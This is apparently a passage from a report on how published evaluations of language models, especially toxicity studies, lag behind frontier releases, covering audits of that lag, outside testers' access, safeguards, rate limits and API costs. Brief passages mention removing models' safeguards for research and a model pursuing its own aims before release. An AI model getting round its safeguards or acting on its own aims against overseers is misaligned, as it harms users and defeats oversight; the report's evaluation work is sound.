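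GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to an analysis that Jaeho Lee published for Epoch AI in July 2026. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the leader had changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that rate, a group that needs half a year to test a model and publish the results can expect three or four new leaders in the meantime.

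Counting only the models that reach first place understates the work for testers, because most new models never do. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on its own index, recorded four launches in eight days in July 2026: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 came in three versions with different scores. None of these models took first place from Claude Fable 5, so a list of leaders would show no change over those eight days.

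### Old models, weaker siblings and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, separate three reasons why a paper may reveal little about the best models of its day.

One is temporal lag: by the time of the test, newer models have overtaken the one that the researchers are using.

Tier lag comes from testing a weaker version of a model instead of a stronger one. Developers often sell a model in several sizes, and the small ones are cheaper. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano on the same day in August 2025, but Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150.00 and GPT-5 nano only 140.85. A study that tested GPT-5 nano the next day would have been about nine points behind, even though the model was new. Gringras and Salahshoor count tier lag only if the stronger version was available at the time of the test and the two were released no more than 90 days apart.

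Finally, a paper may leave out the configuration, such as whether a reasoning mode was on. The audit reports each of these problems separately and gives no overall score.

### The gap in 12,668 papers

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model" and "ChatGPT". This gave 112,303 candidates. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. The two researchers coded a sample by hand to check its decisions. For each paper they then calculated

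gap = ECI of the best model available to the public at the time of the test − ECI of the best model in the paper

Measuring the gap from the best model in each paper favors studies that tested several models. A gap of zero means the researchers tested the leading model, as they did in 17.2% of cases.

The calculation was possible for 12,668 papers. The median gap was 10.45 points, and the middle half of the papers had gaps between 1.12 and 16.72. The highest available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap is about ten months of progress. Medians by field ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education.

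The gap also grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. Researchers switched to better models, but the models they tested improved only about two-thirds as fast as the leading ones, which gained 12.5 points a year.

Vague model names inflate these figures somewhat. In 995 papers from 2025 and 2026, the best model appeared to be GPT-3.5 or older, but only 207 of them named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the others wrote only "ChatGPT", which the audit's main rule treats as GPT-3.5 Turbo, although ChatGPT users in 2025 were probably using a later model. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead chose the likely model by date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points, so vague naming explains only a small part of the gap.

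The result for tier lag is much less secure. Among the 4,014 papers with an eligible better sibling, the median difference was 12.63 points. But 2,588 of those papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available, and the audit's dates for these two models are exactly 90 days apart. Dating GPT-4 one day earlier, to the release date OpenAI gives, puts the pair outside the 90-day limit and lowers the median to 8.54. The median also excludes papers that had no better sibling to test, so it measures how much weaker the tested model was in the remaining papers but not how common it is to test a weaker sibling.

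Papers very often omitted model settings. Of 1,044 abstracts about models with a reasoning mode, 2.2% stated whether it was on, compared with 21.2% of 524 full texts. Only 36 of 3,052 full texts gave all the settings that applied to their model.

### What missing test dates do to the headline figure

Finding the best model available at the time of a test requires knowing the test date. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave that date, and for most papers the audit had only an abstract. Where the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the day of the model's release if that was later.

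Suppose a paper appears on 1 March 2026 and its best model is GPT-5. Under the 180-day rule, the assumed test date is in early September 2025, when GPT-5 was the leading model, so the gap is zero. If the assumed date were the day of publication, Claude Opus 4.6 would already have been available, with 155.55 points, and the gap would be at least 5.55 points. An earlier assumed date gives a smaller gap because competing models were weaker then.

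Across the whole collection, the assumption makes a large difference:

| Time from test to publication | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be 0 days | 14.84 |
| Assumed to be 180 days | 10.45 |
| Assumed to be 365 days | 3.83 |
| Calculated from the date in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 |

The headline figure is probably too high. Gringras and Salahshoor chose 180 days because it is close to the median time between submission and publication. But researchers also need time to analyse results and write the paper before they submit it, so the delay between testing and publication is likely to be longer than 180 days, at least for journal articles.

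The figure of 3.52 points needs no assumption about dates, but the papers behind it are not typical. A date appeared in 28% of medical papers but only 5% of coding papers. Papers with an accessible full text also came more often from 2023 and 2024, when gaps were smaller, so 3.52 is probably too low for the whole collection. The true median gap could plausibly be anywhere from three to ten months of progress. The evidence that a gap exists and is growing is much stronger, because both findings held under every assumed delay and on two other scales of capability.

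Gringras and Salahshoor warn that a result is not wrong just because it came from an older model. A correct measurement of GPT-4 is still correct after GPT-5 comes out. Their audit repeated none of the experiments, so it cannot show which results would change with a newer model. It found no reliable difference between papers with favourable and unfavourable conclusions in how far the tested models trailed the frontier. The problem is more often that conclusions are worded too broadly. By the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models they had tested.

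This caution applies especially to toxicity. The ECI combines benchmarks of abilities such as coding and mathematics, so a model that scores ten points below the leader may write either more toxic text than the leader or less.

### Eighteen months behind in medicine

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured lag in time instead of capability. It drew on 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, covering January 2023 to June 2026. In 5,775 of them, the title or abstract named a model whose release could be dated. For these, the paper counted the quarters between the newest named model's release and the study's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

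Some of this increase was unavoidable. If a developer stops updating a model, it becomes one quarter older every quarter, and studies that continue to use it will show a growing lag. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore calculated what would have happened if researchers had kept to the mix of model families they used in 2023. The average lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 by mid-2026. It actually grew by 0.329, so the move to newer models offset

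1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 56%

of the expected growth. Medical researchers do update their choice of models, but at only a little over half the rate needed to stop the lag from growing.

The median randomised trial tested a model that had come out 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted without peer review). However, when Bin Tareaf and colleagues looked only at studies of model families still receiving updates, trials and preprints had practically the same lag. Overall, 62% of trials had tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. The researchers conclude that trials lag because of the models chosen for them, not because trials take a long time.

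The data don't clearly separate these explanations, because the measure hides the effect of slowness in two ways. A study that names GPT-4 is treated as having used the latest GPT-4 release available at publication, so a slow trial that used an early version looks as current as a quick one. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 when it was new and took two years to finish is counted among the studies of discontinued models. The comparison also includes only 22 trials, all of model families still receiving updates, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that trial length may still have some effect.

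Vague model names also affect this study. It groups "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, and the 2,070 records that mention either have a median lag of eight quarters. Some of those researchers probably used newer models than the calculation assumes.

### Before the test or after it?

The age of a model at publication is the sum of two delays:

age at publication = (test date − release date) + (publication date − test date)

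The delay before testing grows when researchers choose an older model, lack access to a newer one or take a long time to prepare. The delay after testing grows while they write up the results and wait for reviewers and editors. Faster publication would shorten only the delay after testing. Gringras and Salahshoor note that they cannot tell from their data how much of the gap is due to peer review, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured only the total gap.

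A much smaller audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026), covers 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 and makes it possible to separate the two delays for some of them. At publication, the newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old (range 11 to 939). The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the studies, at least one tested model already had a successor from the same family, and only three studies had clearly repeated part of their tests with a newer model.

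Iacono selected the studies for variety, coded them alone, and produced the paper in two days with help from GPT-5.6. The medians therefore describe these 40 studies and are weak evidence about research in general. But he published his notes on every study, including the test dates he found, which makes individual cases easy to follow.

Sheikhalishahi and colleagues tested GPT-5 and two other models on Iranian medical board examinations in September 2025, less than two months after GPT-5 came out. Their article on internal medicine appeared in December, when GPT-5 was 118 days old. Their article on surgery covered the same three models and appeared in the same journal, but not until May 2026, when GPT-5 was 274 days old. Both sets of tests took place in September, so the extra five months came entirely after testing.

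Cheung and Zhang waited longer. They questioned GPT-4o about the nature of science in October 2024, 165 days after its release, and their article appeared 474 days later. Almost three-quarters of the total delay came after the test.

In Xiao and Wang's study of whether models can predict people's social decisions, by contrast, most of the delay came before testing. They added GPT-4o in July 2025, when it was already 14 months old, and published less than seven weeks later. Preprints can also rely on old models. In three of those in the audit, all posted on 15 July 2026, the newest model tested was between 455 and 722 days old. Journal review cannot have caused any of that delay.

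### The lag in toxicity and red-team papers

None of the three audits reports figures for toxicity research. Gringras and Salahshoor's category for other subjects may include some toxicity papers, but they do not analyse those papers separately. None of Iacono's 40 titles mentions toxicity.

Five papers discussed earlier give a first impression of the lag between a model's release and the publication of an evaluation. They were chosen for convenience, so they cannot provide an average for the field. Each lag is a range because the calculation uses only the year of publication. The lower figure assumes publication in January, or in the month of the model's release if that was later. The upper figure assumes publication in December for 2025 papers and in October for 2026 papers.

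| Paper | Year | Newest model tested | Model released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pletenev and colleagues | 2025 | Qwen3 | April 2025 | 0–8 |
| *How Toxic Can You Get?* | 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 1–12 |
| *PersonaHate* (refusal test) | 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 7–16 |
| *ToxiGAN* | 2026 | GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 | 9–18 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 18–27 |

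Even on the most favourable assumption, the newest models in the three 2026 papers were 7, 9 and 18 months old. The table counts Gemini 2.5 Flash from its stable release in June 2025, and counting from the April preview would add two months. The lag can be shorter, however. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* includes GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026, so its lag is at most seven months.

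The lags would be longer if they covered every model in each paper, not just the newest. DeepSeek-V3 was recent when Corbo and colleagues tested it with EvoTox, but the other three models had all come out by April 2024. *PersonaHate* included Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, which was at least 22 months old when the paper appeared.

Some of the delay before testing occurs because researchers who need a model that will not refuse, as Pletenev and colleagues did, cannot use a new release until someone has disabled its safeguards. Medical researchers seldom face this problem. Those who do may deliberately choose an old model, and faster publication would do little to make their results more current.

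## What access do outside testers get to a new model?

Outside researchers cannot test a model until its developer gives them access. The access they get also limits what they can test.

### What each level of access permits

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, testers can only query the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens, and may include permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on the testers' own examples). White-box access gives testers full access to the model, including its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text) and gradients (which show how strongly a small change in one value would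 affect the output).

Charnock and colleagues are concerned with dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, but toxicity tests fit the same scheme:

| Access | What testers can use | Toxicity tests this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and outputs | Fixed prompts like those of 2020, prompt searches like EvoTox, red teaming by hand |
| Grey-box | Token probabilities, some activations, fine-tuning | Stereotype tests on pairs of sentences, estimates of how likely a particular insult is, checks on whether further training undoes safety training |
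| White-box | All activations and gradients, full access to filters | Tracing toxic output back to words in the prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did, and looking for signs of toxicity inside the model |

Testers need only black-box access to measure expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability, but to repeat the 2020 test exactly, they must also be able to set the temperature and top-p.

Token probabilities can save many queries. The probability that a model will continue a prompt with a particular series of tokens w₁ to wₙ is

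P(w₁ … wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose an insult has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.4. Multiplying them gives 0.004, so the model will begin about one answer in 250 with this insult if the sampling settings leave the probabilities unchanged. A tester who draws 25 outputs has about a 10% chance of seeing it, whereas one who can read the probabilities can calculate the risk. But the calculation covers only one wording, and nobody can list every toxic continuation, so testers still need to sample.

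The stereotype test described by Schwöbel and colleagues needs the probabilities of sentences that the tester supplies. It won't work if a service reports probabilities only for text that the model has written.

Researchers use these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues include in black-box access a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had no training in avoiding harm, and a switch that turns off the developer's filters. The public service normally offers neither. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts helpful-only versions in a separate category, along with training data and internal documents. It also classes access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, as grey-box, while Charnock and colleagues class it as black-box. Readers told only that testers had "black-box access" therefore can't tell whether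 they tested the filtered product or the unfiltered model.

### The filters in front of a closed model

Anyone who tests a closed model through its public service is also testing its filters. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released two products that use the same underlying model but different safeguards, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 is for the public, and its safeguards pass queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 is for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and some of those safeguards are off. Fable 5 passes on prompts about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*.

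A toxicity score for Fable 5 can therefore be a mixture of two models' scores. If the service passes a share r of the prompts to Opus 4.8, then

measured rate = (1 − r) × rate for the new model + r × rate for Opus 4.8

Suppose 1% of the new model's answers are toxic and 3% of the older model's are. If r is 5%, the measured rate is 1.1%, close to the new model's rate. If r is 40%, the measured rate is 1.8%, nearly twice the new model's rate.

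Anthropic reports that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. That average describes ordinary use. A list of plain insults would probably trigger the safeguards very rarely, but a red-teaming dataset that mixes hate speech with questions about hacking or weapons could trigger them much more often.

Testers can at least exclude the affected answers if they know which ones came from Opus 4.8. The iTnews article implies that users receive a notice when the switch happens, because it contrasts the switch with another safeguard that works without notice. When that second safeguard detects an attempt to build a competing frontier model, it makes Fable 5 less useful. A toxicity test is unlikely to trigger this safeguard, but the safeguard shows that a developer can change a model's answers without leaving any sign that testers could look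 for.

To separate the model's behaviour from the effect of its filters, testers need to run the same prompts with the filters on and off. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given government testers in Britain and the United States access to several versions of their filters, but ordinary customers cannot choose between versions.

### From first invitation to retirement

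Developers invite some outsiders, under private contracts, to test a model before its release. Britain's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the non-profit groups METR and Apollo Research have tested models from leading developers in this way. Most outside testers are not invited and, according to Brundage and colleagues, have only the same access as any other user.

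The developer may then release the model to selected organisations before offering it to the public. For large tests, the most useful public access is through an API (application programming interface), which lets a researcher's program send prompts automatically. A chat subscription is less suitable. Infobae's *Fecha de lanzamiento de GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that ChatGPT subscriptions include Astra only up to a usage limit, while API customers pay by the amount of text they send and receive.

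Anyone with suitable hardware can get white-box access to an open-weight model's parameters, or weights, without further permission. This access continues after the developer loses interest in the model. Researchers could repeat toxicity tests on GPT-2 in 2026 because its weights are public. Once a developer retires a closed model, outsiders can no longer rerun the tests to check published results. Charnock and colleagues consider continued access to superseded models important for this reason.

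### The restricted releases of 2026

Several of the most capable models of 2026 went to selected organisations first. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April and gave it to nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, through its Project Glasswing programme. It later invited about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers, which all had to meet its security requirements, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic restricted access because the model could find cybersecurity flaws, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

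The public did not get a model of this class until 9 June, when it was released as Fable 5 with the extra safeguards. Mythos 5 itself was at first available only within Project Glasswing. Anthropic planned a broader programme for trusted users, and its later announcement, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, is about its efforts to reach more security teams.

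OpenAI widened access to GPT-6 Astra faster. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the start of its release on 3 September, three days before the date Infobae gives. The first users were enterprise customers of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity platform. Subscribers complained that they could not get access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. All paying customers have since gained access, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*, but OpenAI still reserves the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted defenders.

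Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and offered it first to organisations it had vetted for its Fairwind programme. These partners may not resell or share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, so a company in the programme could not lend its account to a university laboratory. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Google opened the model two weeks later to paying developers and subscribers worldwide, but not to users of its free service. Fairwind members receive a version with specialised cybersecurity capabilities, according to The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

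These restrictions explain very little of the lag in toxicity research. Paying developers waited two weeks for Argon, but the three 2026 toxicity papers whose lags were estimated earlier tested no model less than seven months old. A permanent restriction matters more, because researchers who test only Fable 5 cannot assume that their scores also apply to Mythos 5. The two models may produce similar amounts of abuse, since their known differences concern other topics, but checking this requires access to both.

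### Days instead of weeks

Even invited testers have trouble finishing their work. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers said they had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. They also said that researchers often had to share a single API endpoint (the address to which their programs send prompts) with other testers and soon reached its rate limit, a cap on use over a given period. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025.

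Such limits can make a large toxicity test take weeks or months. The 2020 test took 25 outputs for each of 100,000 prompts, or 2.5 million outputs per model. If an endpoint accepted 60 requests a minute and returned one output for each, the test would take 29 days of continuous running, or about 145 days for each of five groups sharing the endpoint equally. A smaller test with 1,200 prompts would need 30,000 outputs, which one group could collect in a little over eight hours, or in less than two days with a fifth of the capacity. Testers with short access can therefore still test for toxicity, but only with smaller samples.

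Small samples can easily miss rare behaviour. If 1,000 outputs include no toxic ones, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, because

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

A service that gives a million answers a day would still produce 3,000 toxic ones daily if 0.3% of its answers were toxic. Searches like EvoTox need fewer outputs but cannot run all their queries at once, because each round depends on the one before.

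Testers also cannot be sure that the model stays the same during the test. Brundage and colleagues describe developers updating models partway through an evaluation, adding reasoning settings without warning, or substituting a weaker or compressed version when their servers are overloaded. Some API faults appear only after hours of testing. A week-long toxicity test could combine outputs from two versions of a model into one score. Tools that monitor an API for changes in a model's typical output can help detect this, but Brundage and colleagues say this work is at an early stage.

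Starting earlier would give testers more time, but the developer may keep changing the model before its release. A group that starts a month early may therefore test something quite different from the final product. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers who cannot offer more time could offer deeper access instead. Access to token probabilities, for example, allows more precise estimates from fewer outputs.

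Test prompts can also lose their value once a developer has seen them. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to rule out training on evaluation data. A model trained on a toxicity test could learn to answer those prompts politely and still be abusive elsewhere. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days but has promised not to train on it, according to iTnews.

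Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that all these difficulties arise because companies don't have to give anyone early access, so testers need to "stay on their good side". Brundage and colleagues also warn that testers may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to the next model. They do not document a case in which a tester softened a report for this reason, but such a case would be hard to detect because the contracts are usually confidential. Still, a favourable report from an invited tester deserves more trust if the contract guarantees the right to publish unfavourable results.

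### Who gets in early, and what the EU code requires

When developers share non-public access or information, testers mostly use it to study biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and whether models deceive people. Brundage and colleagues do not mention toxicity among these priorities, and they place academic research mainly among the evaluations that rely on public access. Toxicity researchers therefore probably have to wait for public release in most cases, although nobody seems to have counted how often they get early access. Gehman and colleagues are a partial exception, since they used GPT-3 through OpenAI's academic programme in 2020.

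The priorities are understandable, because a model that helps someone build a weapon could do irreversible harm soon after its release. The specialised organisations that test for such risks also have only a few hundred full-time staff between them, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that testing should begin while a model is still in training, because a model that pursues its own aims could do damage before its release. Toxic text does harm mostly when people read it, so there is less reason to test for it that early, but a test shortly before release would let the developer fix problems before millions of people encounter them.

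The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to have independent external evaluations, at least where they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but Brundage and colleagues explain that companies that sign and follow the code are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. As of their January 2026 paper, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

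Signatories to the code must give evaluators "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues report that the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is about four times as long as testers had for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For monitoring after release, signatories must also provide the versions with the fewest safeguards, and their chains of thought. The code does not define "appropriate" in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring at least black-box access in their broad sense, including helpful-only versions and the ability to switch off filters, but they accept that others may read it differently.

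Toxicity researchers probably gain little from these rules. The provisions concern systemic risks, which Charnock and colleagues take to be chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A study of insults or racist jokes does not clearly fall under any of these. Even if it did, the researchers would have no right of access, because the code lets companies choose their evaluators.

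### Terms of use and protection for researchers

Researchers can test a model through its public service without an invitation, but doing so may break the developer's terms of use. A toxicity test can look like abuse, since one account sends thousands of hostile prompts and keeps trying to get hateful answers. If the terms forbid this, the developer may suspend the account. A suspension partway through a test could also bias the results, because the most provocative prompts might remain untested.

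Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments and developers introduce safe harbours for safety research and auditing. These are rules that protect researchers from penalties if they work in good faith and meet certain conditions. Auditors would have to follow established good practice, and the rules would have to ensure that victims of real harm could still hold someone liable. The proposal has a precedent in computer security, where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws under agreed rules and often pay for what they find. Toxicity researchers would also need protection against account suspension, or at least a quick way to appeal, because a developer that promises not to sue could still close their accounts.

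Developers could also give researchers special accounts, possibly with higher rate limits. Brundage and colleagues point out that such accounts would defeat the purpose of some tests. Someone who wants to know whether a company detects and blocks abusive users has to be treated like any other user. A test of how often a model writes insults doesn't have this problem, so research accounts would suit most of the toxicity tests described here. However, Project Glasswing and Fairwind, the access programmes that developers launched with their new models in 2026, choose organisations mainly for their role in cybersecurity, so a university group that studies hate speech would have a weak claim to a place.

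### Why developers restrict access, and possible answers

Developers limit outside testers' access for several reasons. The most obvious is misuse, since a helpful-only model would help a malicious tester with a cyberattack as readily as it would write a slur for a researcher. Another risk is that a tester who learns how to get round a filter could leak the method. Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can work out details of a model's size and design from its token probabilities, so even the modest access that a stereotype test requires may reveal commercially valuable information. Finally, supporting testers takes up staff time and can delay a release.

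Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can probably manage these risks. Testers can use some grey-box and white-box methods through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Companies can also issue temporary accounts, record everything testers do, require them to sign confidentiality agreements, or have them work on site. A single contact person would reduce the burden on other staff. Brundage and colleagues give an example from company takeovers, where a separate "clean team" examines confidential records without passing them to colleagues who could exploit them commercially.

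A secure testing environment should prevent testers from copying the model and prevent the developer from watching the tests, since the developer could otherwise prepare future models for those particular prompts. One way to build it is with a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with PySyft, a software framework from OpenMined, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools of this kind need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large computations.

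The case for deeper access is based mostly on comparisons with other industries and experiments with open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues know of no outside evaluators who have tried full white-box access on a closed model, so their view that the risks of such access are manageable is untested on the models with the most commercial value at stake. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who also work for organisations that test models and would benefit from wider access.

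Toxicity tests should be among the easier tests to arrange access for, because running a fixed set of prompts with the filters on and off requires no view of the weights, gradients or training data. A developer could run the unfiltered model inside a secure environment that accepts only approved prompts and releases only toxicity scores. Testers could not use the model for anything else, but they would still learn how much of a product's low toxicity comes from the model and how much from its filters.

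## What does it cost to test one more model?

Testers who have access to a model still have to pay for its answers, either by buying them from a service that runs the model or by running it on hardware they own or rent. The cost varies so much with the model and the kind of test that a group may easily afford one toxicity test but not come close to affording another.

### The bill for a paid service

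Services that offer a model through an API charge by the token, with one price for the text the customer sends (input) and a higher one for the text the model writes (output). For a fixed list of prompts, the bill is

cost = prompts × samples × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + scoring

where "samples" means the number of outputs per prompt, and the token counts are averages for one prompt and one answer.

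In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026). Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens each and takes 25 answers of 150 tokens to every prompt. The 25,000 answers require

- 25,000 × 50 = 1.25 million input tokens, which cost $5
- 25,000 × 150 = 3.75 million output tokens, which cost $75

The total is $80 before scoring.

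Reasoning changes this figure more than anything else. Adi (2026) points out in *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* that services charge the output price for the text a model writes while working through a problem. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the output grows to 53.75 million tokens and the total cost to $1,080, even though the answers to be scored are no longer. Adi adds that Opus 5 reasons by default, so a tester who doesn't check this setting may get the larger bill.

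A set the size of RealToxicityPrompts has 100 times as many prompts, which raises the two totals to $8,000 and $108,000. The same calculation for other models, using the list prices that Libnanews gives, shows how much the choice of model matters:

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 25,000 answers | 25,000 answers with reasoning | 2.5 million answers | 2.5 million answers with reasoning |
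|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $2 | $27 | $200 | $2,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $40 | $540 | $4,000 | $54,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $80 | $1,080 | $8,000 | $108,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | – | $2,160 | – | $216,000 |

Two cells for Fable 5.2 are empty because customers cannot turn off its reasoning, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic also tells customers to leave out the temperature and top-p settings for this model, so testers cannot reproduce the 2020 test's sampling with it, whatever their budget.

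The figure of 2,000 reasoning tokens is an assumption. A model may need far fewer to finish half a sentence, and more to decide whether a hostile request is acceptable. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 16,000 per call in tests of much harder tasks. If every answer used that many, the $80 test would cost $8,080. Actual bills also vary widely. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, one pass over 65,228 records cost $8.79 with a cheap hosted model and $642 with a reasoning model, even at a discount.

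Cost also depends on the length of the answers. Gehman and colleagues stopped each continuation at 20 tokens, and their prompts averaged about 12 tokens. At Opus 5.5's prices, 2.5 million prompts and continuations of those lengths would cost about $1,120 without reasoning, so the $8,000 figure comes largely from letting the model write a full paragraph.

A long system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, raises the cost further. Over 25,000 requests, a prompt of 2,000 tokens adds 50 million input tokens, or $200. Services usually charge less for input that they have recently processed and stored, or cached. *Think or Remember* (2026) therefore separates cached from uncached input tokens when calculating the cost of 1,598 API responses. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens, which would reduce the extra $200 to about $10 plus a charge for storing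 the prompt.

Scoring can cost nothing or nearly as much as running the test. Perspective API is free until it closes, and Detoxify runs on an ordinary computer. A judge model uses tokens to read its instructions and each answer, then to write a verdict. If this takes 500 input and 50 output tokens per answer, grading 25,000 answers would cost about $2 with GPT-6 Luna and $75 with Opus 5.5, which would nearly double the total cost of the test.

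These prices go out of date quickly. Woolf (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July, five weeks after announcing the model. The 25,000 short answers would have cost $23.75 the day before the cut and $4.75 the day after. Flagship prices have fallen more slowly. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra did in September, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*. Prices also rise when introductory offers end. TecAdmin lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10 until 30 November and twice as much afterwards.

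### Running an open-weight model

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware pays nothing per token, but the hardware must have enough memory to hold the model. A good first estimate is

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 14 GB, which fits on a single good graphics card. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 GB at one byte each. A common server has eight data-centre cards with 80 GB each, which hold only 640 GB in total. Adding a ninth card would make room for the parameters but leave little memory for the text being processed. DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, which speeds it up, but all of them have to be in memory because it uses different ones for different tokens.

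The cost of testing varies greatly between models. A university group with one graphics card can run Mistral 7B thousands of times for the price of the electricity, but it cannot run DeepSeek-V3 at all.

The easiest way around the barrier is to rent access to a hosted model. Several companies host large open-weight models and charge by the token, as the developers of closed models do. Corbo and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 this way for their EvoTox experiments. The price can be very low. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026), 2,158 calls to a hosted DeepSeek V3 cost $0.86. At that rate, 25,000 calls of similar length would cost about $10.

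Customers who rent an open-weight model usually cannot inspect its activations or gradients, as they could if they ran it themselves, and the host decides how the model runs. DeepSeek's own service, for instance, lowered the temperature that Corbo and colleagues had requested. Prices also change, so a quoted price needs a date. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) counted 252 price changes in one month among 374 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Most models kept their price all month, but the median change was 24%, and increases were almost as common as cuts. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that some models became more expensive over time, generally because the cheapest hosts had stopped supporting them. A group repeating a published toxicity test may therefore pay more than the original researchers did.

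The other way to get around the memory barrier is to compress the model. Quantisation does this by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which makes its value less precise. At four bits (half a byte) per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model shrinks to 3.5 GB and DeepSeek-V3 to about 336 GB, which fits on five 80 GB cards.

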